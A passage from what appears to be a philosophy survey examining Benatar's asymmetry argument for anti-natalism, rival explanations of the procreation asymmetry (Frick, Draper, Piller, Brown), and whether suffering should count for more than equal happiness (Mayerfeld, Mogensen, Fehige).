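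Benatar considers repairing Boonin's account by saying that when we compare existing with never existing, we should be concerned only about actual people, and only that things not be worse for them. This would fit the other judgments, but Benatar objects that it is no longer a moral principle, and Boonin himself says we need a moral principle to get from claims about value to conclusions about what we should do. The objection is weak coming from Benatar, because he also moves from claims about value to claims about duty, and Boonin can treat that step as needing no further justification if Benatar can.

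The last objection repeats the one against Weinberg. Benatar constructs an alternative to the Actual Persons Principle. Under this alternative, it is prima facie wrong to *fail* to choose an option that results in there being an actual person for whom we have made things better. Combined with the Relational Symmetry Principle, this would create a duty to have Mira and would contradict all four judgments. Boonin needs to explain why his principle is preferable. He might say that somebody suffers when we break his principle but nobody suffers when we break the alternative. Benatar again asks why we should look at what happens when we break a principle instead of when we follow it. He thinks any answer will have to rest on some asymmetry between harming and benefiting. He mentions the possibility that preventing harm takes priority over providing benefits, but he says this priority would lead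 to anti-natalism by another route, since human life contains so much harm.

The example of the glass on the beach supports Boonin's explanation as much as Weinberg's. If we owe somebody a duty, we can wrong them by breaking it, whether or not harm generally matters more than benefit. Boonin only has to say that Mira's parents wrong nobody if they don't have her, and he does not have to say that her 3 units of suffering take priority over her 10 units of happiness.

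### The promise model

Johann Frick's *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020) develops an idea close to Narveson's comparison with promises. Suppose Ann is wondering whether to promise to water her neighbour's plants. She has a reason to make sure that *if* she promises, she waters them. She can satisfy this reason by promising and watering, or by not promising. She goes against it only if she promises and then doesn't water them. So Ann has a reason not to make a promise she will break, but no reason to make one just because she would keep it.

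Frick thinks that our reasons to make people's lives go well have the same form. We have a reason to make sure that if somebody exists, their life goes well. Having Leo goes against this reason, because he would exist and his life would go badly. We satisfy it whether or not we have Mira. So we have a reason not to create miserable people, but no reason to create happy ones. Nebel's view that goods depend on conditions is similar, but it is about what is good for a person, while Frick's is about our reasons.

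The promise model also fits the other judgments. Giving a child's happiness as a reason to have the child is as odd as Ann saying that she promised to water the plants so that she would have a promise to keep. People regret breaking a promise, but nobody regrets, for the promise's sake, never having made it. There is nothing to be sad about on an empty planet because nobody's life there is going badly, whereas distant people who suffer do exist and their lives are going badly. Unlike the explanations of Harman, Metz, Weinberg and Boonin, this is a single explanation of all four judgments, and it refers to a feature of reasons that we recognise in other parts of life.

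Benatar's two long replies to critics came out years before Frick's paper, so they don't address it. He could object that "their life goes well" leaves open the real question, which is whether the reason applies to a person's pain alone or to their whole life. If the reason is to make sure that anybody who exists is free of pain, then having Mira goes against it, because she would have 3 units of suffering, and not having her satisfies it. Frick avoids this only by choosing to apply the condition to her life as a whole. That choice is natural, and Yoshizawa's dilemma shows that Benatar faces it too and that the four judgments support applying the condition to whole lives.

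McMahan's distant planet, with many happy inhabitants and a few miserable ones, is a harder case for the promise model. Keeping ninety-nine promises does not make up for breaking the hundredth. If our reasons about possible people are like this, the few miserable lives give us a reason not to populate the planet, and the happy lives give us no opposing reason. People who find it obvious that populating the planet is permissible will need more than the promise model to explain why.

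### One explanation or several?

Benatar claims his explanation is simpler than Metz's because it covers all four judgments, while Metz has to offer several explanations and still leaves one judgment out. The table shows which judgments each explanation covers and whether it counts against having Mira. A "yes" means the explanation, if correct, would account for the judgment.

| Explanation | Duties | Reasons | Regret | Distant places | Counts against having Mira? |
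|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benatar: asymmetry applied to each pain and pleasure | Yes, but it adds a duty not to create happy people | Yes, but it adds a reason against happy lives | Yes, but it adds relief | Yes, but it adds relief | Yes |
| Yoshizawa: the same asymmetry applied to whole lives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harman: stronger reasons against suffering | Yes | No | In part | In part | Only if applied to each pain |
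| Chappell: happy lives are good but costly to create | Yes, while there is a cost | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it | No |
| Metz: start only lives worth continuing | Half | No | No | None offered | No |
| Weinberg: interests depend on existence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boonin: two principles | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Frick: reasons conditional on existence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if applied to whole lives |

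Explaining four judgments with one principle is an advantage, but a smaller one than it looks, because the judgments are not fully separate evidence. The man who concludes that his neighbour is away has three separate clues in the post, the car and the curtains, but he would gain no evidence by counting each letter as another clue. Benatar's judgments about regret and distant places both compare somebody who exists and suffers with somebody who doesn't exist, so whatever explains one is likely to explain the other. Weinberg's simple fact explains both.

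The judgment about duties may also have a different source from the judgments about feelings. We already accept different explanations for why we should not steal and why we feel sad at funerals. Combining Boonin's Actual Persons Principle with Weinberg's metaphysical fact would explain three of the four judgments, using ideas that also apply elsewhere. Only the judgment about reasons would remain unexplained, so it is the most useful of the four to Benatar. He supports it mainly by saying that people who think about it will notice something odd.

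Harman uses a case like McMahan's to describe another advantage of Benatar's explanation, which the table leaves out. If a woman conceives now, her child will have a disease that causes some suffering and then death at around forty. Most people think she should wait and have a different, healthy child, even though a life of forty years can be well worth living. Benatar can explain this judgment because, on his view, she harms the child by causing everything bad in its life and gives it no compensating benefit. Boonin's principles cannot explain it, because the child with the disease is not worse off for existing.

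But Harman points out that people also ordinarily accept that it is permissible to have an ordinary child. Benatar's reasons why the woman should not have the child with the disease count against having the healthy child as well, so he keeps one common judgment by giving up another. He thinks it begs the question to count anti-natalism against his explanation, and Yoshizawa agrees. Rejecting the asymmetry simply because it leads to anti-natalism would certainly beg the question. But Benatar's evidence includes the common judgment that Mira's parents had no duty to have her, so it is less clear that the judgment that they do nothing wrong, which is also common, should carry no weight at all.

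### Whose explanation goes deeper?

Benatar accuses Weinberg and Boonin of relying on an asymmetry that they haven't explained. The same criticism applies to his own asymmetry, since his only support for it is the judgments themselves. His reply to Bayne, that his explanation stops at a deeper level, does not answer this criticism.

An explanation in terms of value is also probably no deeper than one in terms of duties or reasons. A utilitarian would disagree, since utilitarians derive duties from the value of outcomes, but Benatar does not assume utilitarianism, and many of his readers think that some duties have nothing to do with making outcomes better. Lohmar argues that defenders of the procreation asymmetry should look for its source in moral theory, for example in stronger duties not to harm than to benefit or in the idea that rights are negative, rather than in an asymmetry in value.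 If a promise can give Ann a reason to water the plants without any theory about the value of promises, a conditional reason to make people's lives go well can be just as basic as a claim about absent pain.

Hallich's *David Benatar's Argument from Asymmetry* (2022) defends Benatar's argument as basically correct but criticises the attempt to support it as the best explanation of other moral intuitions. As its title indicates, Yoshizawa's *The Wrong Inference to the Best Explanation for Anti-Natalism* (2025, *Res Publica*) also rejects this attempt. The dilemma about parts of lives and whole lives, which he set out four years earlier, is already a strong reason to do so.

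Benatar's argument therefore fails as an inference to the best explanation. He shows that Metz and Boonin leave several judgments unexplained and that Harman's difference in strength is too mild for what he wants to explain. But his explanation has to be better than every rival, and it is not better than Frick's conditional reasons or the version of his own asymmetry that applies to whole lives. Both explain the four judgments without implying, as his explanation does, that we should be relieved that an island has no happy inhabitants.

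This leaves open whether the basic asymmetry is true. Benatar says it strikes him as "a fundamental moral truth", and that he added the supporting judgments because he expected people to abandon it once they saw what it implies. Someone who finds it as obvious as he does can go on believing it without support from the four judgments, but someone who needs them as a reason to believe it can accept all four and explain them with Frick's account instead.

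## If the asymmetry is true, does it follow that existing is always a harm?

Even if the basic asymmetry is true, Benatar needs a further step to conclude that it is better never to have lived. He relies on what Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, calls a "simple dominance rule", by which one option is better than another if it has an advantage over it and no disadvantage. In Benatar's table, never existing has an advantage in the pain row and no disadvantage in the pleasure row.

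Nebel's example of the three children shows that the rule can fail if "not worse" means "incomparable" instead of "exactly as good". Some philosophers therefore accept Benatar's four claims, at least on some reading, but reject his conclusion.

### Does it matter how much happiness there is?

Metz (2011), in *Are Lives Worth Creating?*, looked for points in Benatar's case that a sensible reader could reject. One of his objections was that the amounts of good and bad in a life must matter. Benatar answered that existence is a harm "irrespective of how much pain and pleasure X might experience", since pleasure is never an advantage over never existing.

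Metz also asked why somebody who never exists is not worse off than they could have been. Benatar replied that the missing pleasures would have been good if the person had existed, but that if the person never exists, it makes no sense to judge those pleasures "by the standards of absent pleasure for an existing person".

Both answers are fair, because Metz had granted the asymmetry at this point. But they assume that happiness can affect the comparison only by being an advantage of existing. A fact can matter without counting in favour of the other side. Suppose a witness says she saw a man at the station, and we then learn that she had lost her glasses. This takes away our reason to think he was at the station, but gives us no reason to think he was somewhere else. Philosophers call a fact like this an undercutting reason, and Draper argues that a person's happiness is one.

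### Draper's two ways of ranking

Draper imagines Jane Doe, who would have an exceptionally good life with some suffering in it. Draper agrees with Benatar that Jane's pain is a reason to prefer that she never exists, and that Jane's own good gives no reason to prefer that she does exist. But Draper denies that it would be better if Jane never existed, because Jane's happiness more than makes up for her pain and so undercuts the reason that the pain provides.

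Draper proposes what she calls the Fundamental Asymmetry to explain why happiness would undercut this reason instead of outweighing it. A person's pain is bad in itself unconditionally, while her pleasure is good in itself only if she exists at some time. Benatar's four claims follow from this. Jane's pain is bad and its absence is better, even if she never exists. Her pleasure is good if she exists, and missing it is then bad for her. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value and its absence is no loss. Nebel's view that goods depend on conditions is similar, but Draper reaches her conclusion by asking how to rank two outcomes when different things have value in each.

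If Mira exists, both her happiness and her suffering matter. If she never exists, only her suffering does. To compare the two outcomes, we need to know which of these standards to use. Draper describes two approaches:

- **Shared standards only.** We use only the standards that hold in both outcomes. Mira's suffering counts in both and her happiness in only one, so we compare the outcomes by her suffering alone, and never existing is better. This is Benatar's conclusion.
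- **All standards are equal.** We compare the outcomes twice, once by each set of standards. If the two rankings agree, that is the overall ranking. If they disagree, the outcomes are incomparable.

Draper uses no numbers, but those for Mira, Leo and the Lucky Child show what happens when we treat all standards as equal.

| | By the standards that hold if the child exists | By the standards that hold if the child never exists | Overall |
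|---|---|---|---|
| Mira (10 happiness, 3 suffering) | Existing is better by 7 | Existing is worse by 3 | Incomparable |
| Leo (3 happiness, 10 suffering) | Existing is worse by 7 | Existing is worse by 10 | Existing is worse |
| Lucky Child (1,000,000 happiness, 100 suffering) | Existing is better by 999,900 | Existing is worse by 100 | Incomparable |

Draper prefers this approach mainly because it agrees with common sense. If the good in a person's life far exceeds the bad, most people think it would not have been better for that person never to have lived. Counting only the shared standards contradicts this judgment. She also argues that while both outcomes are still possible, it isn't rational to favour one set of standards over the other. Her approach still accounts for Benatar's four judgments. Leo's existence is worse by both sets of standards, so there is a reason not to create him.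 Mira's existence is neither better nor worse, so there is no reason to create her for her own sake and no reason not to.

Benatar would probably object that Draper's common-sense judgment simply denies his conclusion. That would be a good objection if she were trying to refute the asymmetry, but she accepts it and uses the judgment only to choose between two ways of applying it.

Ordinary choices also count against using only the shared standards. Suppose a man has no interest in dogs but would love a dog if he had one, and that he would dislike paying vet's bills whether or not he loved the dog. If he counted only what matters to him in both cases, he would have to conclude that he is better off without a dog, however much he would love it. Few people would accept this way of deciding. Benatar could say that creating people is different, but he would then need a reason to use only the shared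 standards there and nowhere else.

Another problem with Draper's view is that it implies existing is not better even for the Lucky Child, so people who think the child is lucky to be alive will find it too weak. On this view, the amounts of happiness and suffering matter only for settling whether a life is good or bad on balance. Once it is good, a million more units of happiness make no difference to the comparison. Draper thinks there are also impersonal reasons to prefer that Jane exists, since a happy life brings the world a little closer to perfection.

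She also has no explanation of why pain and pleasure differ in this way. She calls her Fundamental Asymmetry "extremely puzzling" and says she has only moved "the asymmetrical bump in the rug a little further". But her argument depends on the difference. If pain, like pleasure, mattered only when its subject exists, then by the standards that hold if Leo never exists, his life would be neither better nor worse than no life. That ranking would conflict with the one that holds if he does exist, so she could no longer say that creating him makes things worse.

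### Piller's two standpoints

Piller denies that pain and pleasure differ in this way. He thinks nothing is good or bad for somebody who never exists. If a family with two children loses its house in a fire, this is bad for the family, but not for a third child the parents never had. Piller argues that on Benatar's view it would be bad for the third child too, because Benatar judges situations by the interests that a possible person would have had.

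Piller still thinks that an existing person can compare her life with never having lived. He begins with Kierkegaard's remark that you will regret marrying and also regret not marrying. You would miss companionship if you were single and freedom if you were married. Whether marriage is better is therefore ambiguous, because each option brings its own standards. Piller applies the same idea to existing and never existing. "From here", as he puts it, a person can judge by her own interests and be glad that she is alive. "From there", assuming that she never exists, nothing is better or worse for her.

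On this reading, Benatar's two claims about absence are both true, but from different standpoints. From the standpoint of existence, the absence of a person's pain would be better for her than the pain, while from the standpoint of non-existence, the absence of her pleasure is no worse for her, since there is no such person. Piller says Benatar's argument is invalid because it judges pain by the standards of existence and pleasure by the standards of non-existence.

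He shows this by reversing the argument. A person's pleasures are an advantage of existing when judged from the standpoint of existence. Her pains are no disadvantage when judged from the standpoint of nonexistence, because nothing is bad for somebody who never exists. By the dominance rule, existing is then a benefit in any life that contains something good. Leo would benefit from existing because of his 3 units of happiness, and his 10 units of suffering would not count. Nobody would accept this, but the reasoning has the same form as Benatar's. Piller thinks we should reject both arguments and judge pain and pleasure by the same standards. If we judge both from the standpoint of existence, happy lives are better than never existing for the people who have them, and miserable lives are worse. If we judge both from the standpoint of nonexistence, nothing matters.

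This objection is harder for Benatar to answer because of his reply to Metz. He told Metz not to judge the missing pleasures of people who never exist by the standards we apply to people who do, and Piller could ask him to treat their missing pains the same way.

Benatar could answer that he never changes standpoint, since he judges absent pain and absent pleasure alike by the interests the person would have had. But Piller replies, as Harman and Lohmar do, that a person with those interests would also have wanted the pleasure, so its absence would be worse for her and Benatar's fourth claim would be false. Benatar would do better to adopt Draper's Fundamental Asymmetry. If pain is bad unconditionally, he can count absent pain as good without leaving the standpoint of non-existence, so Piller's charge no longer applies. But he would then have to defend ranking outcomes only by the standards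 they share.

### The pinprick

The dominance rule ignores the size of an advantage, so Benatar accepts that a single pinprick would make a life of utter bliss worse than never existing.

Benatar is indifferent between never existing and a painless life with 1,000,000 units of happiness. He would still be indifferent if the life had only 10 units, but on his view adding one pinprick to the original life makes it worse than never existing. His point that the harm is tiny doesn't answer the objection, which is that the blissful life with a pinprick is not even slightly worse than never existing.

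One way to avoid this result is to give the happiness of possible people some weight, but less than their suffering. McMahan takes this view and argues, in response to Belshaw, that it supports the conclusion that having children is generally permissible. Suppose a unit of happiness gave only a thousandth as strong a reason as a unit of suffering. The blissful life would still provide a reason of strength 1,000 to create it, and the pinprick a reason of strength 1 not to. But this view conflicts with Benatar's fourth claim, because it implies that something is lost if the happy person never exists.

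Draper keeps the fourth claim but avoids the result. By the standards that hold if the person exists, the blissful life is far better than no life, with or without the pinprick. By the standards that hold if the person never exists, her bliss is worth nothing and the pinprick is slightly bad. Because the two rankings differ, Draper can say that the pinprick does not make it better never to have lived.

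### Brown's Jemima

Brown (2011), in *Better Never to Have Been Believed*, said that Benatar's theory has a defect well known from similar theories. He described three possible worlds. In world A, a person named Jemima doesn't exist. In world B she exists but feels neither pleasure nor pain, and in world C she feels only pleasure. Brown took Benatar's view to imply that, in terms of Jemima's own good, C is better than B and both are exactly as good as A.

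Benatar replied that Brown had misunderstood him and that A is better than B. This fits Benatar's fourth claim, since a Jemima who exists and never feels pleasure is missing something. Brown accepted the correction in *Reply to Benatar* (2013), changed the example so that Jemima feels some pleasure in B and more in C, and marked the new worlds with asterisks.

| World | Jemima's life | Compared with A, on Benatar's view |
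|---|---|---|
| A | She never exists | |
| B | Neither pleasure nor pain | Worse |
| B* | Some pleasure, no pain | Equally good |
| C* | More pleasure, no pain | Equally good |

The last two verdicts follow because Benatar is indifferent between painless lives and never existing. But C* is surely better for Jemima than B*, so they can't both be exactly as good as A. Brown adds that Benatar's view would be bad enough if it merely failed to imply that C* is better than B*.

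Benatar could extend his answer about world B. If it is bad for Jemima to have no pleasure, perhaps it is also bad for her to have less than she could have had. B* would then contain something bad and would be worse than never existing. But almost any life could contain more pleasure, so on this reply even a painless life of bliss would be worse than none. Benatar would also have to stop saying that we should be indifferent to lives that contain only good things, because there would be hardly any such lives.

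Draper's approach solves Brown's problem more simply by making B*, C* and the blissful life with a pinprick all incomparable with never existing, but it requires giving up the claim that existence is always a harm.

### Parfit's problems about populations

Benatar also defends his conclusion by arguing that it solves problems about future people that Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

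One of these is about adding happy people to a population. Parfit imagined ten billion people with equally blissful lives, then added another ten billion who affect nobody else and whose lives are good but less blissful. He thought this could not make the world worse. But a world where all twenty billion are almost as well off as the first ten billion seems better than the unequal one. If the original world is at least as good as the equal world of twenty billion, it must be better than the unequal one, so adding the people made things worse. Denying that the original world is at least as good means accepting that a larger population can make up for slightly worse lives. Parfit feared that repeating this step would lead to what he called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people in bliss.

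Benatar avoids the contradiction by saying that adding people makes things worse because it harms more people. Draper finds this hard to believe when the added people are very happy. Parfit imagined a world with only Adam and Eve, both blissful, and then the same world with billions more people whose lives are only slightly less blissful. Benatar thinks it would have been better to add nobody. Draper points out that Benatar would have to say this even if the added people were happier than Adam and Eve and so raised the average.

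Benatar also avoids the repugnant conclusion, provided that the people in the vast population suffer. Draper therefore imagines that they have very little pleasure and no pain, while the ten billion have enormous pleasure and a little pain. Nobody in the vast population is harmed by existing, so Benatar must say theirs is the better world. He concedes this but thinks such lives are impossible, because a long life with little pleasure would contain long periods of tedium, which is a kind of suffering, and a short life would be bad because it is short. Draper replies that imaginary people who never feel pain could also spend most of their time feeling nothing in particular, and that a short life may lack good things without containing anything bad.

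Parfit's non-identity problem has the same form as McMahan's and Harman's cases of women who could wait and have a different child. In Parfit's example, a fourteen-year-old girl has a child. Because she is so young, he has a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. Benatar can explain why many people think she should have waited, but as in Harman's case, his explanation also counts against having the later, happier child.

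Yoshizawa (2024), in *Anti-natalism is incompatible with Theory X*, makes a general objection to this defence of anti-natalism. "Theory X" was Parfit's name for the theory, not yet found, that would solve all of these problems. Yoshizawa argues that Benatar's views are "extensionally inadequate", meaning that they don't correctly distinguish the cases where having a child is wrong from those where it isn't. In the case of the girl, for example, a solution has to explain why having a child now is wrong and why waiting and having one later is not, and a theory on which both are wrong explains only the first. Benatar could say that waiting is the less harmful of two wrongs, but people who share Parfit's intuition don't think that waiting would be wrong.

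Draper answers that the two children's lives are incomparable in terms of the children's own good, but that the world would be better with the happier child in it. On her view, waiting is therefore better but not a duty. She accepts that some people will find this unsatisfying, but prefers it to saying that even the later child should not exist.

### Does the view make death better?

Some critics think that if never existing is better than living, dying must be better than living on. Benatar denies this because people who already exist have an interest in continuing to live, and death deprives them of good things, whereas somebody who never exists loses nothing. In *The Human Predicament* (2017), he adds that death may also be bad simply because it annihilates the person. Draper finds his denial persuasive, but Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, does not.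 Leak argues that death is a loss overall only if the rest of a life would contain more good than bad, and that Benatar can't say this of most people because he argues separately that even the best lives are very poor. Leak also thinks that annihilation is not bad enough to change the result. Leak's conclusion is about the value of death, not about what anybody should do, and it depends on Benatar's pessimism about the quality of life. People who reject that pessimism have no reason to accept the conclusion, even if they accept the basic asymmetry. The conclusion doesn't clearly follow from the pessimism either, because Benatar sets a stricter standard for starting a life than for continuing one. A life that he considers too poor to start may still be well worth continuing.

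## Does suffering count for more than an equal amount of happiness?

Benatar holds that happiness never counts in favour of creating somebody. On a more widely held view, happiness does count, but suffering counts for more. People can accept this view and still reject the basic asymmetry, so the claim about weight needs its own defence.

Let H be the total happiness in an outcome and S the total suffering, both in units that take account of intensity and duration. Then:

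value = H − k × S

The number k is the weight of suffering relative to an equal amount of happiness. Classical utilitarians such as Bentham set it at 1. If suffering counts for more, k is greater than 1.

Imagine a village of 100 people. Ninety-nine of them have lives like Mira's, with 10 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. The other villager, Tom, also has 10 units of happiness, but a disease causes him 103 units of suffering. In total, the village has 1,000 units of happiness and 400 of suffering.

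| Weight of suffering | Sum | Compared with no village |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1,000 − 400 = 600 | Better |
| k = 3 | 1,000 − 1,200 = −200 | Worse |
| No amount of happiness outweighs the suffering | None needed | Worse, however happy the villagers are |

The verdict changes at k = 2.5. With k at 3, the village would become worth having if each villager had slightly more than 2 extra units of happiness. In the last row, making everybody a million times happier would not change the verdict.

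Strict negative utilitarianism holds that only suffering matters and that we should minimise it. Weaker forms also count happiness, but for less than suffering. A threshold version lets happiness outweigh ordinary suffering, but not suffering beyond a certain depth. If k is 1 for ordinary suffering, the village without Tom is worth 99 × 7 = 693. If Tom's suffering is deep enough to cross the threshold, adding him makes the village worse than no village at all.

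### Popper's appeal for help

Popper wrote that human suffering makes "a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that there is no similar call to make a man happier when he is already doing well. Braus (2024), in *Compassionate Principlism*, finds the same attitude in medicine. Doctors must treat the sick and comfort the dying, but have no matching obligation to make healthy people healthier. A cosmetic surgeon defending her work will probably mention the distress it relieves.

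These examples are about what people ought to do, and a duty can be more urgent without the outcome being more valuable. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, illustrates this with a case from Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. A healthy young woman will soon develop one of two equally likely impairments. One would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometres, and the other would keep her in bed most of the time. She must choose now between a drug that would cure the slight impairment and a drug that would slightly ease the severe one. People are generally indifferent between the drugs, which suggests that the benefits are about equally large. But if half of a group will get the slight impairment and half the severe one, people strongly prefer to help those who will be worse off. Similarly, Popper could be right about the appeal for help even if k is 1.

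We may also have practical reasons to deal with suffering first. Woodard quotes J. J. C. Smart's remark that Mill and Bentham might disagree about whether poetry is better than pushpin, a children's game, but would agree that an occasional visit to the dentist is better than chronic toothache. If people agree more about what is bad for them than about what is good, efforts to relieve suffering will go wrong less often. Woodard notes that the philosophers who say this offer no evidence for it.

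In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, Kious denies that suffering has special moral significance, even in medicine. He defines suffering as distress at a threat to something a person cares about. This definition fits grief or fear better than the physical agony that the best-known arguments for giving suffering extra weight rely on.

### Mayerfeld's two drugs

The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld argues in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999) that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. He imagines a drug with no drawbacks that gives people joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents. If equal happiness and suffering mattered equally, this drug would be as important as anaesthesia, but Mayerfeld thinks it clearly would not be. Mathison adds that we should imagine giving the two drugs to the same person at different times, so that fairness between people doesn't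 affect the answer.

Mathison agrees with Mayerfeld's conclusion but thinks the example could be explained another way. In his view, the worst pains are more intense than any pleasure humans can feel. When people imagine surgery without anaesthesia and then imagine euphoria, they may be comparing 100 units of pain with 40 units of pleasure. If so, they would prefer anaesthesia even if k were 1. Telling them to suppose the intensities are equal doesn't help much if they cannot imagine a pleasure that intense.

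Mathison therefore prefers an argument of Mayerfeld's that considers pain and pleasure separately. Mayerfeld judges that the suffering in a bleak lifetime, without close companions or much enjoyment, would be less bad than the suffering in twelve hours of extreme torture. This suggests that the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity. If badness rose with the square of intensity, for example, one hour of pain at intensity 4 would be as bad as sixteen hours at intensity 1. Pleasure seems different, since Mathison would not prefer twelve hours of euphoria to a lifetime of mild pleasures such as films and good meals. On this view, k rises with the intensity of the suffering.

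This argument avoids the problem of imagining equal intensities, but it supports less than Mathison claims. Suppose that a pleasure of intensity *s* has a value of *s*, and a pain of the same intensity has a badness of *s*²/10. At intensity 20, the pain counts twice as much as the pleasure (40 against 20). At intensity 5, it counts half as much (2.5 against 5). So badness can rise faster than intensity without mild pains counting for more than equally mild pleasures, which makes the argument much better evidence about severe pain than about mild pain.

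In Mathison's other case, a patient wakes up in hospital not knowing whether he has had his operation. The operation is extremely painful, he has to be conscious throughout, and a drug then erases his memory of it. Anyone in his place would hope that it was over. If the operation caused equally intense happiness instead, he would be only mildly disappointed to learn that he had already had it. But people may react more strongly to bad prospects than to good ones, and if so, the patient would feel this way whether or not suffering counts for more.

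### What makes a pleasure and a pain equal?

The formula requires us to match amounts of pleasure and pain without first deciding how much they matter, which is hard in practice. Woodard tried comparing 30 minutes in a warm bath with 30 minutes of being cold, at temperatures that made the pleasure and the pain seem equally intense. He then asked himself whether adding both to his life would make it better or worse, but he couldn't reach a confident answer. He suspected that his judgments of intensity already depended on judgments of value.

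Psychologists ask people to match sensations of different kinds, such as the loudness of a sound and the sweetness of a taste. Woodard thinks the same method might work for pleasure and pain, at least within one person. The philosopher Thomas Hurka points out that we can make rough comparisons, since the pain of torture is obviously more intense than the pleasure of eating a jelly bean. He also suggests measuring intensity by attention, because a pain takes up more of our attention as it grows, until we can think of nothing else, and intense pleasures also take up attention. Mathison concludes that the claim about weight is meaningful, even if our comparisons are vague. He guesses that the pleasure of a morning coffee might be about as intense as the unpleasantness of cough syrup.

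Hurka's measure meets the objection that "equal" just means "equally important", but the value of k depends on the measure we choose. Suppose one method counts 10 units in Tom's toothache and another counts 20, while both measure pleasure in the same way. A weight of 3 by the first method is then a weight of 1.5 by the second, although the toothache is just as bad. Pain may also grip attention more than an equally intense pleasure does, so matching by attention could give a lower k than matching by how the experiences feel. Anyone who says that suffering counts three times as much therefore has to say how they matched the units. The vaguer claim that agony counts for much more than any comparable joy is easier to defend.

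*Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* attributes pain's extra weight to its effects on us. Pain motivates us to pursue certain ends while distracting us from pursuing them, so it is partly self-defeating. Someone with a migraine badly wants to finish her work and go home, but the migraine stops her from concentrating. This would explain why pain does more harm than an equal pleasure does good, but it would not show that pain counts for more in itself, because the extra harm comes from pain's effects.

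Some people defend equal weights by suggesting that natural selection may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, but that other minds could feel pleasures as intense as any pain, and that those pleasures would matter just as much. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* answers that equal weight doesn't follow from equal intensity. This is correct, but the unequal intensities that humans feel also don't show that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness.

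### Can one person's pleasure make up for another's pain?

Popper also wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, and "especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". (Braus misattributes this sentence to Parfit.) In the village, Tom gets none of the other 99 people's happiness, so it is hard to see how it could make up for his disease.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit agreed that benefits to other people don't compensate a person for a burden, unless perhaps the person loves them. But he distinguished this from the claim that benefits to others can never morally outweigh the burden. A vaccination programme may protect thousands of children and make one child ill. Protecting the others doesn't compensate the sick child, yet most people think the programme is justified.

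The point about compensation also applies to happiness. If we take 10 units of happiness from Ann to give 11 to Ben, Ben's gain doesn't compensate Ann. So the separateness of people is, if anything, an objection to adding up gains and losses across different lives, and it gives no reason to set k above 1.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, in *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, describes a view on which suffering differs from a missing good that troubles nobody because suffering is a problem for somebody. On this view, creating something unproblematic in one place cannot undo a problem in another. That would explain why no number of happy villagers could make up for Tom's suffering. But the view depends on the assumption that only problems count, which anyone who thinks happiness is good in itself will reject.

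### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that the threshold version follows from claims that many people find plausible, though he doesn't say that we should accept it. He derives the conclusion that one kind of life is so terrible that adding a single such life makes the world worse, no matter how many happy lives we add with it.

He compares tortured lives with lives that are just barely not worth living, which we can call slightly bad lives. His two main premises are:

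- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
- Any number of happy lives, however good, can be outweighed by enough slightly bad lives.

He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who are unaffected by a choice don't change the ranking of the options. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
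2. One tortured life must then also be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were at least as good as 1,000 of them, two would be at least as good as 2,000, and ten billion would be at least as good as ten trillion, which contradicts step 1.
3. Take any number of happy lives. By the second premise, adding enough slightly bad lives, say a million, makes the whole package worse than adding nobody.
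4. Replace the million slightly bad lives with one tortured life. By step 2, this makes the package even worse.
5. So any number of happy lives together with one tortured life is worse than adding nobody.

Anyone who gives suffering a fixed finite weight must reject the first premise. Suppose that with k at 3, a tortured life is worth −1,000,000 and a slightly bad life is worth −1. Ten billion tortured lives are worth −10 quadrillion, so more than 10 quadrillion slightly bad lives would be worse. This is the reverse repugnant conclusion, the mirror image of Parfit's. Changing k changes the number of slightly bad lives needed but doesn't avoid the conclusion. Mogensen's argument is therefore as much a problem for people who choose k = 3 as for classical utilitarians.

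Another response is to reject the second premise. Mogensen describes a theory that gives each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial goods and bads. The deep score has priority, so no number of slightly bad lives, which are bad only in trivial ways, can outweigh the best human lives. He thinks whether we accept the premise matters for judging the world as it is. In 2007, American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat, typically slaughtered at four to eight weeks old. If the chickens' lives are slightly bad and the second premise is true, there may be enough of them to outweigh the good in human lives.

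Denying that we can rank every pair of populations helps less. Mogensen shows that a weaker conclusion still follows, about some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, rather than one. Ten billion is still small compared with the expected number of future people, which is 10²⁸ by an estimate he cites, a billion billion times as many.

Many people find the threshold plausible because of stories like Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. Some citizens leave when they learn this. Mayerfeld draws a similar lesson from an older version of the story and holds that "the bliss of millions cannot justify the lifelong torture of one". Mogensen replies that walking away does nothing for the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in wrongdoing than as a judgment about how good the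 city is. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and the city doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy its happiness. Mayerfeld says he still has his reaction when the child's suffering is not a means to anyone's happiness.

### Fehige on extra wishes

The views so far give happiness some weight, at least when the suffering is not too deep. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, removes H from the formula. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a world's value depends only on whether preferences are satisfied or frustrated. He then argues for antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. On this view, creating an extra preference and then satisfying it does no good.

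In Fehige's example, we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman named Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Her new wish is satisfied, but we don't seem to have done her any good. Fehige thinks that, in general, a satisfied wish leaves us no better off than never having had the wish, while an unsatisfied one leaves us worse off.

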